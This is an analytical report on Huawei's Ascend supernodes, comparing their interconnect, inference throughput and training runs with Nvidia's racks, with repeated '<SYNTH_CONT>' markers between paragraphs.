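The 910C cluster also has more network bandwidth relative to its compute than the GB200 rack. Each 910C has a slower link than a Blackwell chip (0.4 TB/s against 0.9 TB/s), but it has 0.51 TB/s for each PFLOP/s of BF16 compute, compared with 0.36 TB/s for the chip in the GB200 rack. This gives the cluster some extra capacity for the additional communication that weaker chips require.

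The CloudMatrix's lead over Nvidia's rack depends on the number format, as it does for single chips. With eight-bit numbers, the CloudMatrix reaches about 580 PFLOP/s and the GB200 NVL72 about 360. The CloudMatrix is no faster with four-bit numbers, while the 72 B300s in a GB300 rack reach at least 970 PFLOP/s. For inference with models compressed to four bits, one current Nvidia rack can therefore do more arithmetic per second than all 16 of the CloudMatrix's racks.

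### Injection and bisection bandwidth

Huawei could still build a non-blocking network at 384 chips but, according to Epoch AI, not at 8,192. The larger system's advertised bandwidth is therefore not guaranteed when all its chips communicate at once.

Suppose eight chips are split into two groups of four. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network (its injection bandwidth), for a total of 8 TB/s. The links inside each group are fast enough for any pattern of traffic, but a single link connects the groups, and it carries 1 TB/s in each direction. Chips that exchange data only within their own group each get the full 1 TB/s. If all four chips in one group send to the other group at once, they share the single link and each gets 0.25 TB/s.

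Bisection bandwidth, the smallest capacity between any two equal halves of a system, measures this narrowest point. Here it is 1 TB/s in each direction, compared with 4 TB/s for a non-blocking network of the same chips. Both networks have a total injection bandwidth of 8 TB/s, so a specification sheet that gave only that figure would not show the difference.

Software can avoid this slowdown by limiting the traffic between groups. In the example, if only a quarter of each chip's traffic has to cross to the other group, the link carries exactly 1 TB/s and no chip slows down. A hierarchical network, which has fast links nearby and less capacity further away, can therefore perform as well as a non-blocking one for some jobs and much worse for others.

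### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. According to Epoch AI, its layout, called UB-Mesh, joins 64 chips within a rack and 16 racks into a pod of 1,024 chips, then uses another layer of switches to join eight pods. The full system has 128 racks of chips and 32 of network equipment, and takes up about 1,000 square metres of floor. Zuo and colleagues call the CloudMatrix network a precursor of this design, but any two chips in a CloudMatrix get nearly the same bandwidth wherever they sit. In the Atlas 950, neighbouring chips have the shortest and strongest connections, and traffic between distant pods shares links that may be congested.

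The table compares both Huawei systems with the Nvidia racks of the same period. Each total is the chip's rating multiplied by the number of chips, except where Huawei gives its own total.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 8,192 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 160 | 1 |
| BF16 (PFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | about 4,100 | 288 |
| 8-bit (PFLOP/s) | 580 | 360 | 8,200 | 1,260 |
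| FP4 (PFLOP/s) | none | 720 | 16,400 | 2,520 |
| Accelerator memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 1,152 | 21 |
| Memory bandwidth (PB/s) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 33 | 1.6 |
| Link per chip, one way (TB/s) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

In the 2025 keynote, Xu claimed 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming Rubin system, 15 times the memory and 62 times the interconnect bandwidth. The computing figure is about right for FP8. The memory figure is modest, because 1,152 TB is about 55 times the memory on a Rubin rack's accelerators, and Xu apparently counted the memory of Nvidia's CPUs as well. The bandwidth figure needs more caution, because Xu's 16.3 PB/s is a sum of injection bandwidths, calculated by multiplying 8,192 chips by the 2 TB/s that each can send and receive combined. In a non-blocking rack, such a sum also determines how much data can cross the middle of the network, but in a hierarchical system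 it does not.

Epoch AI notes that Huawei publishes neither the bisection bandwidth nor the bandwidth between pairs of chips, but an example shows how much they could matter. If every chip exchanged data evenly with all the others, seven-eighths of the traffic would leave its pod. If the links out of a pod could carry a quarter of what its chips can send, each chip could then use only about 0.29 TB/s of its 1 TB/s. The quarter is an assumption, and nobody outside Huawei can say whether it is too low or too high.

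The protocol does not remove this problem, though Huawei's description can give that impression. According to a company press release reproduced in *Huawei unveils new UnifiedBus computing architecture for SuperPoDs and clusters* (Baldock, 2026), UnifiedBus replaces more than ten protocols, raises bandwidth from the order of 100 GB/s to terabytes per second and cuts the round trip from 7 microseconds to 2. It also gives all the memory in a supernode one set of addresses, so a chip can read another chip's memory, or a CPU's, much as it reads its own. Epoch AI accepts that this unifies how programs find and use resources, but points out that different distances still involve different links and switches.

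It is unclear how many full-size systems exist. According to Jin's *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (2026), the Atlas 950 shown in July 2026 had 1,024 chips. That is one of the eight pods in a full-size system. The 256 TB of memory in the title is more than 1,024 chips carry themselves, so it probably includes memory attached to the CPUs. TechNode reported that Huawei had said by September that supernodes with the 950 were in commercial use. On 30 November, Huawei Cloud opened its 950 cluster service to customers abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

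A cluster of 950DTs for foreign clients had started operating in southern China earlier that month, at a cost of 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million (ServerNews, *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, 2026). At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, that would buy at most 7,500 chips, even if the buildings, switches and cables cost nothing. The cluster is therefore very probably smaller than one full SuperPoD, which has 8,192 chips. If most customers buy single pods, the switches between pods matter less, and so does the size of a full pod.

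### What the larger domain is good for

For jobs too large for one Nvidia rack, the size of Huawei's domain is an advantage, and its network could be far from non-blocking and still be better than Nvidia's. Nvidia's bandwidth falls sharply at the edge of the rack, to 0.1 TB/s per chip for the GB300. In FP8, 8,192 of the 950DTs have about as much computing power as 1,820 B300s, which would fill 25 racks. Those B300s can exchange about 180 TB/s in total between racks. Huawei's system would match that if each of its chips could send just 0.022 TB/s over long distances, a forty-fifth of its injection bandwidth.

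Jobs that do fit in one Nvidia rack are a harder test for Huawei. Matching the 72 B300s of a GB300 rack in FP8 takes 324 of the 950DTs, or just over five Huawei racks. Splitting the work among 4.5 times as many chips also raises total traffic to roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as much, if traffic grows as the fourth root or cube root of the number of chips. To keep up, Huawei would need to deliver about 0.3 TB/s per chip between racks of the same pod. That is under a third of what each chip can send into the network and seems achievable, though Huawei has not shown it. Matching Rubin would be harder, because one Rubin rack has the FP8 arithmetic of 1,260 of the 950DTs, which is more than a pod holds. Work that stays inside one Nvidia rack would therefore have to pass through the top layer of switches in Huawei's system.

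The supernode's size helps most clearly with memory. At ten bytes per parameter, training a model with 10 trillion parameters takes about 100 TB before counting activations. That fits in the accelerator memory of a single pod of 1,024 chips with 144 GB each, but would take five Rubin racks. According to Baldock's press release, chips can also store activations in ordinary CPU memory elsewhere in the system, which reduces how much HBM each chip needs. This may help a company short of HBM as much as the extra bandwidth does.

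Mixture-of-experts models also suit the design because their messages are small. Epoch AI quotes Huawei saying that 96 per cent of these messages are two bytes long. Huawei gives the interconnect's latency as 2.1 microseconds, compared with about 3 for the best existing technology between cabinets.

In the same release, Huawei makes a broader argument about utilisation, claiming that models use as little as 20 per cent of the computing capacity of a 100,000-chip cluster built in the traditional way. That would leave much room for improvement, but the figure comes from Huawei, which wants to replace that approach.

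Xu's projections for the Atlas 950 are less dramatic. Xu projects 17 times the training throughput of the 384-chip system, or 4.91 million tokens per second, with 21 times as many chips. Each chip would therefore train about a fifth more slowly than a 910C, even though it has a faster link and computes faster in FP8 than the 910C does in BF16. For inference in FP4, the projected gain is 26.5 times. Xu did not name the model used for either figure.

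### Optical links, faults and assembly

Xu explained that copper cables can carry this much data between at most two cabinets, so a supernode spread over many cabinets needs optical fibre. Each end of a fibre needs a transceiver, a small module that turns electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 transceivers in a CloudMatrix 384, or 18 for every accelerator, each carrying 400 gigabits per second. Most serve the fast network. Nvidia's fast network inside the NVL72 uses copper and needs no transceivers.

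In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system, called Ranger, that would have joined 256 H100s with optical links and two tiers of switches. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia dropped it because the transceivers and the second tier made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted the same drawbacks because it had weaker chips and, in their view, no shortage of power.

Larger systems have more faults because they have more parts. If a transceiver failed on average once in five million hours, a system with 6,912 of them would lose one about every 30 days, and a system with 48,000 about every four days. Xu said that Huawei's network detects a fault in an optical path and switches to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, too fast to affect the application. He also said that Huawei had made optical links 100 times more reliable and extended their range beyond 200 metres.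 These are the company's own claims, and Xu gave no failure rates.

In its latest design, a 4,096-chip supernode based on the next Ascend generation, Huawei has replaced pluggable transceiver modules with optical engines that sit close to the processors, an arrangement known as near-packaged optics. According to the company release in newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), 5,500 of these engines replace 48,000 modules of 800 gigabits per second, save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time the system runs without a fault. 杨 (2026), in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*, also gives 48,000, while TechNode gives 40,000. The larger number fits better, since 5,500 engines at 7.2 terabits per second carry about as much as 48,000 modules. Huawei puts the system's availability at 99.8 per cent, which would mean about 17 hours out of service a year.

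Avoiding almost twelve modules per chip saves a lot of hardware, which suggests how much a large supernode with conventional optics would need. The new system is also smaller than the one Xu announced a year earlier for the same generation, which was to have up to 15,488 chips. Huawei may still build the larger system, but the change is consistent with very large domains being costly.

Epoch AI thinks the difficulty of assembling these machines is underrated, because Nvidia had manufacturing trouble with a rack of 72 chips and the full Atlas 950 has more than 100 times as many.

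### Why 72 and 8,192 are not comparable

Epoch AI objects to comparing the NVL72's 72-chip domain directly with the Atlas 950's 8,192-chip domain. Any chip in an NVL72 is guaranteed the full 0.9 TB/s to any other, even when all the rest are exchanging data too, so a programmer can place the parts of a model anywhere in the rack and expect the same speed. The Atlas 950's chips share a protocol and a memory space, but the speed between them depends on where they sit, the pattern of the traffic and how well the software keeps heavy exchanges local.

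Nvidia could also build a hierarchical network of thousands of chips. It has had less reason to because its stronger chips fit more of the tightly connected work into one rack, and the larger network would need more switches, more optical modules and more complicated software. Nvidia's own domains are still growing, although a 576-chip version based on Rubin Ultra, with copper inside the racks and optics between them, has been delayed to 2028, according to recent reporting.

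A supernode can still be useful when its performance depends on where a job's chips are. Communication also varies this way in Google's Ironwood system, which joins up to 9,216 TPUs in cubes of 64 chips, with optical switches between the cubes. As with Huawei's design, operators have to match the job to the network. Outsiders can judge Nvidia's racks from their published bandwidth, but to judge the Atlas 950 they would need its bisection and pairwise bandwidth, or results from real workloads.

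## Measured inference on Huawei systems

Huawei published two papers in 2025 that measure the performance of DeepSeek models on the CloudMatrix 384, and in December 2026 DeepSeek published figures for the newer Ascend 950DT. These results leave little doubt that Huawei's systems can serve large models to many users. Whether those systems outperform Nvidia's depends on whether one measures throughput per chip, per watt or per unit of peak computing power.

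### DeepSeek on the CloudMatrix 384

Zuo and colleagues, from Huawei and the Chinese model-hosting company SiliconFlow, tested software called CloudMatrix-Infer. In *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), Huawei's xDeepServe team described the software behind Huawei Cloud's model service. Both teams ran DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models in INT8.

| | CloudMatrix-Infer | xDeepServe, peak test |
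|---|---|---|
| Chips | 96 for prefill, 160 for decode | 144 |
| Prompt and answer (tokens) | 4,096 and 256 | 2,000 and 2,000 |
| Prefill, tokens/s per chip | 5,655 | not reported |
| Decode, tokens/s per chip | 1,943 | 2,400 |
| Time per token for each user | 49.4 ms | 50 ms |
| Users per chip during decode | 96 | 120 |
| Guessed tokens accepted | 70% (assumed) | 90% |

Zuo and colleagues' headline prefill figure of 6,688 tokens per second is higher, but it is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across the experts.

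The last row of the table accounts for part of the difference between the two systems' rates. Both use multi-token prediction, in which a small extra part of the model guesses one more token and the full model checks the guess in its next step. Each step then yields an average of 1.7 tokens if 70 per cent of guesses are right, and 1.9 if 90 per cent are. A step in xDeepServe takes about 95 milliseconds, so at 70 per cent acceptance its rate would fall from 2,400 to about 2,150 tokens per second. xDeepServe's shorter conversations account for most of the remaining difference, since CloudMatrix-Infer reached 2,360 tokens per second with prompts of 2,048 tokens. The two papers probably describe about the same performance.

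Faster responses reduce throughput. At a limit of 30 milliseconds per token, Zuo and colleagues could serve only 24 users per chip, and throughput halved to 974 tokens per second. At 15 milliseconds, they could serve only eight users per chip, and throughput fell to 538 tokens per second, a total drop of 72 per cent.

The xDeepServe paper has no such series. Its conclusion presents 2,400 tokens per second as a production figure, but the team measured it in a test with fixed prompt and answer lengths, where all the prefill finished before decode began. For a production workload on 128 chips, with prompts averaging 13,000 tokens, the team reports that the first token took 900 milliseconds and each later token took 34.8 milliseconds, but does not report throughput.

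### How the software reaches these rates

CloudMatrix-Infer divides the machine into separate pools for prefill, decode and caching, so that a long prompt doesn't hold up users waiting for their next token. The caching pool stores the KV cache of earlier text in the servers' CPU memory. If a new prompt repeats that text, as in a long conversation, the chips fetch the stored data instead of computing it again. With 90 per cent of the prompt in the cache, prefill throughput was 2.28 times as high as without caching. Part of this gain came from the supernode's fast network, which gave up to 1.52 times the prefill throughput of the data center's ordinary network. In xDeepServe, Huawei also runs some of the prefill on older 910B chips and keeps the 910Cs for decode, which is useful to a company short of chips.

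During decode, CloudMatrix-Infer uses 320 logic dies to hold the model's 256 ordinary experts, 32 copies of an expert that every token uses, and 32 spare copies to relieve the busiest experts. The dies must exchange tokens and results in every expert layer.

Fused communication operators speed up this exchange by combining a calculation and the sending of its result, which conventional programs handle in separate routines. On the CloudMatrix, a fused operator can write directly into another chip's memory. Collecting the results took 149 microseconds with 256 dies, compared with 360 for DeepSeek's software on 256 Nvidia H800s. However, the H800s had to use their slower scale-out network, while Nvidia's newer racks keep the exchange among 72 chips on the faster scale-up network.

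Communication still takes about 36 per cent of each decode step in xDeepServe. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so a collection that takes 312 microseconds on average sometimes takes 2,939. A larger xDeepServe arrangement used all 384 chips, with attention on 480 dies and experts on the other 288. Throughput per chip was 2,400 tokens per second, the same as with 144 chips.

Eight-bit integers (INT8) have only 256 evenly spaced values, so a few very large numbers can force the rest to be rounded coarsely. Zuo and colleagues rescale the numbers before rounding, with a separate scale for each token, and keep the most sensitive steps in formats with more bits. On 16 benchmarks, their INT8 version never scored more than 0.8 points below DeepSeek's official service.

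### Dividing by peak arithmetic

Zuo and colleagues claim higher "compute efficiency" than published results on Nvidia chips. This is tokens per second divided by the chip's peak eight-bit rate, which is about 1,500 TFLOP/s for the 910C and 1,980 for the H100 and H800. The table compares their results with those of SGLang, an open-source inference program, and DeepSeek's profile of its own software. It uses the idealised prefill figures, as their claim does, and the last row adds tokens per second divided by memory bandwidth.

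| | 910C, CloudMatrix-Infer | H100, SGLang | H800, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens/s per chip | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
| Prefill, per TFLOP/s | 4.45 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Decode, tokens/s per chip | 1,943 | 2,172 | 2,325 |
| Decode, per TFLOP/s | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Decode, per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 607 | 648 | 694 |

Per chip, the 910C comes last in both stages, 10 to 16 per cent behind. That is still a good result for Huawei, because DeepSeek had earlier put the 910C at 60 per cent of an H100's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. The 910C also beat the average of 1,850 tokens per second that DeepSeek reported from its live service on H800s.

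The 910C comes first only when throughput is divided by peak arithmetic performance. That ratio shows roughly how well the software uses the chip, and Huawei's engineers clearly use theirs well. But the question is whether good engineering and large numbers of chips can offset a low peak, and the ratio leaves that weakness out. It is also a poor measure of efficiency for decode, because memory bandwidth usually limits decode speed. If Huawei had switched off a third of the chip's arithmetic units and decode had run no slower, the ratio would have risen by half. When throughput is divided by memory bandwidth instead, Nvidia's chips lead again.

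Newer hardware also changes the ranking per watt. The CloudMatrix draws about four times as much power as a GB200 rack but has 5.3 times as many chips, so it draws about three-quarters as much power per chip. To match the 910C's 1,943 tokens per second on a per-watt basis, a Blackwell chip has to produce only about 2,600, which is 20 per cent more than SGLang got from an H100. If decode speed rose in proportion to memory bandwidth, which is 2.4 times the H100's, a Blackwell would produce about 5,200 tokens per second. That is 2.7 times the 910C's output per chip and twice its output per watt.

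Better software alone would be enough to erase Huawei's decode lead, even per TFLOP/s. SGLang needed a gain of only 17 per cent on the H100, and DeepSeek needed 10 per cent on the H800. Gains of that size are common. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured an improvement of about 1.7 times on Nvidia's B200 within six weeks of a model's release, with no change of hardware. Huawei's software will have improved as well, so the 2025 comparison is a poor guide to either company's current performance.

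### The Ascend 950 in service

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT, along with figures from two hours of live traffic. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, reports that prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, that the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, and that each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. That speed is nearly seven times what each user would get under the 2025 papers' target of 50 milliseconds per token. The short wait for the first token on such long prompts suggests that most of the text was already in the cache.

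DeepSeek gave the same figures for an unnamed rival. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because the code supports no other type of Nvidia chip. The table combines 赵's figures with throughput shares from 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). The two attention rows come from DeepSeek's published rates for one software component, for which the Nvidia chip is a B200.

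| Measure | 950DT | Share of the rival's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for one user at low load | 332 tokens/s | 94% |
| Decode throughput | – | 42% |
| Revenue per chip per hour, live traffic | 117.9 yuan | 37% |
| Attention arithmetic in decode | 372 TFLOP/s | 36% |
| Prefill throughput | – | 33% |
| Attention arithmetic in prefill | 425 TFLOP/s | 31% |

DeepSeek would thus need about 2.7 Ascends to match its revenue from one rival chip. If the rival is a B200, that ratio falls between its advantages over the Ascend in memory bandwidth (2 times) and FP8 arithmetic (4.5 times). The Ascend does better in decode than in prefill, as the roofline model predicts. Revenue is an imperfect measure of throughput because it also depends on load, prices and how much of each prompt is cached.

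The 94 per cent figure for a single user is the least informative of these numbers. With one user, most of a chip's arithmetic units are idle, so weak chips look almost as good as strong ones. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second for one user on Nvidia's cut-down H20, compared with 384 on the B300.

钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* appears to analyse DeepSeek's comparison. It shows that the gap between the two chips grows with load, from 7 per cent with eight users to 64 per cent with 256. It reports that the weaker chip has 17.9 per cent of the stronger one's peak arithmetic and 36.9 per cent of its measured output. By the measure in Huawei's 2025 paper, the weaker chip would score twice as high as the stronger one, even though the stronger one produces 2.7 times as many tokens.

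There may be little left to gain from tuning the Ascend's attention software. 赵 reports that it reaches 98.5 per cent of the chip's available arithmetic in prefill and 86.1 per cent in decode. If the B200 does the same work in BF16, it reaches about 60 per cent of its peak in prefill and 46 per cent in decode, so Nvidia's attention software has more room for improvement. This may not hold for components other than attention.

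DeepSeek works closely with Huawei on this software, so its figures are not independent. They are still more credible than either chipmaker's marketing, because DeepSeek runs the same model on Huawei's and its rival's chips and reported that Huawei's chip reached little more than a third of the rival's performance. Outsiders can't fully reproduce the figures because, according to Faisal, the released code leaves out the cache system, the separation of prefill from decode, and part of the load balancing.

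Other claims for the 950 are weaker evidence. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax gets 1,589 tokens per second per chip, as many as other developers' models get on Nvidia's GB300. Because the models differ, the result may owe as much to MiniMax's model as to Huawei's hardware. Huawei projects 19.6 million tokens per second for the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD, according to Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*. That is about 2,400 per chip, only 24 per cent more than the same projection implies per chip for the CloudMatrix.

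### Tests by outsiders

No organisation independent of Huawei and its customers appears to have published a comparison of Ascend and Nvidia throughput using the same model and test program. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has the benchmark best suited to this, but launched it with only Nvidia and AMD chips. In June 2026 Shan and colleagues, who work on that benchmark, wrote that they had Huawei performance numbers and planned a like-for-like comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200. They do not seem to have published it by early December.

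Outsiders have published narrower measurements. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, ran small tests of memory and computing speed on a 950PR. They found that Huawei sells the 950 in many variants, with different numbers of working cores and different memory, because only a fraction of dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. A result for one variant may not hold for another. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software mature.

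Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, came to nearly the opposite view after running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 older Ascend 910s at a university in Shenzhen. Yu had to make twelve changes to Huawei's version of a common inference program and switch off several features that raise throughput. Low-level faults kept stopping the service, so another program had to check it every 30 seconds and restart it if it had stopped. Total throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell beyond that. The models did eventually run correctly. Yu warns that the performance figures are rough, and there was no Nvidia system for comparison.

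Some of these troubles probably came from the software version and the settings. The software vendor Alauda ran the same model on 16 Ascend 910B3s, and its *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)* reports no errors in 480 requests at each load level, up to 32 at a time. Shan and Patel looked at a newer chip and at software that DeepSeek's engineers had written for it. An expert team can evidently get good results from Ascend chips, while an ordinary customer may get much less from them. Ordinary customers' results also matter for a national total, unless most of the chips go to a few very capable companies.

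No independent comparison exists yet, so the best estimate of the current gap comes from DeepSeek's figures, in which a 950DT achieves roughly a third to two-fifths of a Blackwell chip's performance when serving many users. Those figures come from a 128-chip supernode, and Huawei's own tests used at most 384 chips. Nobody has published inference measurements from an 8,192-chip Atlas 950, so it is unknown how much the links between its distant racks slow it down.

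## Training runs on Chinese chips

Weak chips are less suited to training than to inference, but several Chinese developers have trained large models from scratch on domestic chips. They used a few thousand chips at first and about 50,000 in 2026. The biggest documented runs used roughly 10^25 FLOP, a little over a quarter of the compute Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Almost all the figures come from the developers themselves.

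Training runs on Chinese chips used to be rare. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western hardware to train more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. They name Spark 3.5, which the Chinese company iFlytek released in January 2024, as the first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips.

### Huawei's own models

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu Team trained a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens. The team used 8,192 Ascend chips with 64 GB of memory each, which is consistent with the 910B, the predecessor of the 910C. The chips were in ordinary eight-chip servers connected by links of 200 gigabits per second, so the run did not use a supernode.

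A common rule estimates the arithmetic that training requires:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four to calculate the gradients. For Pangu Ultra this gives 1.07×10^25 FLOP. The team reports an MFU of 52 per cent. If that held throughout, and each chip had the peak of 376 TFLOP/s that Blablová and Rahman list for the 910B, the run took about 77 days. About 4,000 H100s at 40 per cent MFU would have finished in the same time.

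Much of the engineering was meant to reduce the time chips sat idle. The team ran 128 copies of the model, dividing each into eight groups of layers and giving each copy 16 pieces of the batch. A simple pipeline schedule would have left every chip idle for 7/23 of the time, or 30 per cent. The team instead gave each chip six smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model, which cut the idle share to 7/103, or 6.8 per cent, and brought MFU to about 43 per cent. Most of the remaining gain came from merging separate routines, including some that calculate and some that communicate. With twice as many chips and the same batch, each copy would receive only eight pieces, and the idle share would nearly double to 12.7 per cent.

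The team also reports no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error that can force engineers to return to an earlier checkpoint. It attributes this to changes in the model's design, so the lack of spikes is weak evidence of how often the chips failed.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently because data must move between experts and the load on them is uneven. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), from the same team, reports training a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active for each token, on about 6,000 Ascends. MFU rose from 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 chips to 30.0 per cent. Nearly half of the improvement came from using memory more efficiently and overlapping communication with computation. Most of the rest came from reducing delays in the host CPUs, which had issued work too slowly to keep the accelerators busy.

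To fit the model to the chip, the team also simulated how about 10,000 possible designs would run on the Ascend 910B. It chose one with wide layers because the chip has a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to its memory and network bandwidth.

That 30 per cent may not be comparable with other developers' figures. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 per chip. By the rule above, this is only 15 per cent of the 910B's peak. Huawei may be counting attention arithmetic, which the rule leaves out, or assuming a lower peak for the chip.

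Tokens per second per chip is a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on Nvidia's H800 at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. That is about 1,540 tokens per second per chip, more than six times Huawei's rate on a model of similar active size. This gap is wider than the difference in the chips' peak speeds. The H800's peak is 2.6 times the 910B's in BF16, or 5.3 times if one counts the FP8 arithmetic that DeepSeek used for most of the training.

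### Meituan and China Telecom

Meituan, a food-delivery firm, carried out the largest run by a company other than Huawei. Its *LongCat-2.0* model card describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. By the same rule, the run took about 1.0×10^25 FLOP, slightly less than Pangu Ultra, although the model has 12 times as many parameters.

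Meituan describes its hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods". But it said it used Huawei's communication library, HCCL, according to *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026), so the chips were almost certainly Ascends. They were probably 910Cs, since the 950DT was not yet in mass production. The technology site i-SCOOP puts the cluster at 50,000 cards.

In *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, xyzlabs relays another article's report that Meituan reached an MFU of over 30 per cent and cut its average daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent. A cut of that size would matter a great deal, because a cluster of 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour at the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3. Meituan also reports no rollbacks, which probably means it never had to discard progress because the training itself had gone wrong,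 though chips may still have failed.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At 30 per cent of a 910C's peak, 10^25 FLOP takes about 500,000 chip-days, or ten days on 50,000 chips. Meituan says pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from raw text, took "millions of accelerator-days". Even two million would imply an average utilisation of 7.5 per cent, or 15 per cent if Meituan counts each of the 910C's two dies as an accelerator. Some of the difference may come from restarts, trial runs and attention over very long texts, which adds arithmetic that the rule leaves out. The 30 per cent may also describe only the periods when training ran smoothly, and the project as a whole may have used its chips much less efficiently.

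The model is good. Meituan measured its score at 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming in real software projects. OpenAI reported 58.6 per cent for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic reported 69.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, pre-trained a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to its Xingchen AGI Lab's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). The company released the weights of one version in late November, according to Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026), and is now training models with a trillion parameters.

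This run is some evidence that supernodes help with training. The lab spread the stored parameters over many chips, kept the heavy traffic this creates inside each supernode and sent only gradients between supernodes, so it no longer needed a pipeline. In a test on 1,024 chips with very long texts, throughput was 14.5 per cent higher than with a simple pipeline and 7.5 per cent higher than with a better one. Further software changes cut the time per step from 31.8 to 24.5 seconds.

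The lab also found that background tasks on CPUs slow training more in larger clusters, which have more servers that can hold up the rest. Reserving some CPU cores for training and moving background tasks to others raised throughput by 1 to 2 per cent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 per cent on 8,192.

The table sets the four runs side by side. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Chips | MFU | Training FLOP |
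|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 2025 | 135 billion (all) | 13.2 trillion | 8,192, probably 910B | 52% | 1.1×10^25 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | 718 billion (39 billion) | – | about 6,000, probably 910B | 30% | – |
| LongCat-2.0, 2026 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | over 35 trillion | about 50,000, probably 910C | over 30% | 1.0×10^25 |
| Xing 4, 2026 | 285 billion (17 billion) | – | 8,192 910C | – | – |

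*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) describes a growing number of Chinese laboratories experimenting with domestic chips for earlier phases of training in smaller projects. The models it covers include GLM-Image, an image generator from Zhipu.

### Distance from the frontier

The leading American developers don't publish how much compute their training runs use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph projected that the largest runs would reach 10^28 FLOP around the end of 2027. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, that implies about 2×10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, about 200 times as much as LongCat-2.0 or Pangu Ultra. This figure is extrapolated from a trend, but even if it is five times too high, the gap is still a factor of 40.

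The size of Meituan's cluster explains only part of this gap. At 30 per cent MFU, 50,000 910Cs could perform about 9×10^25 FLOP in three months, which is nine times the compute used to train LongCat-2.0 but less than a twentieth of the projected frontier run. To match that run's 2×10^27 FLOP in the same time, Meituan would need about 1.1 million of these chips.

No one has published results from a training run on 100,000 or more Ascend chips, although Huawei is deploying a cluster of 256,000. The jump from Pangu's 8,192 chips to Meituan's 50,000 is encouraging for Huawei. But China Telecom's experience with CPU delays suggests that each increase in scale exposes problems that engineers could ignore at smaller scales.

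Some developers say they are short of computing power. MiniMax founder Yan Junjie gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and called limited computing power the biggest constraint in building it, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026).

### DeepSeek's failed run

DeepSeek had much less success when it tried in 2025 to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The site 4o4-ai, summarizing reporting by The Register, lists poor chip quality, slow links between chips and immature software as problems.

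Huawei completed its Pangu runs at about the same time, so Ascend chips could evidently train large models. Huawei's engineers had inside knowledge of the software and had designed at least one of their models to suit the chip. DeepSeek had developed its methods on Nvidia hardware and presumably wanted to keep using those methods.

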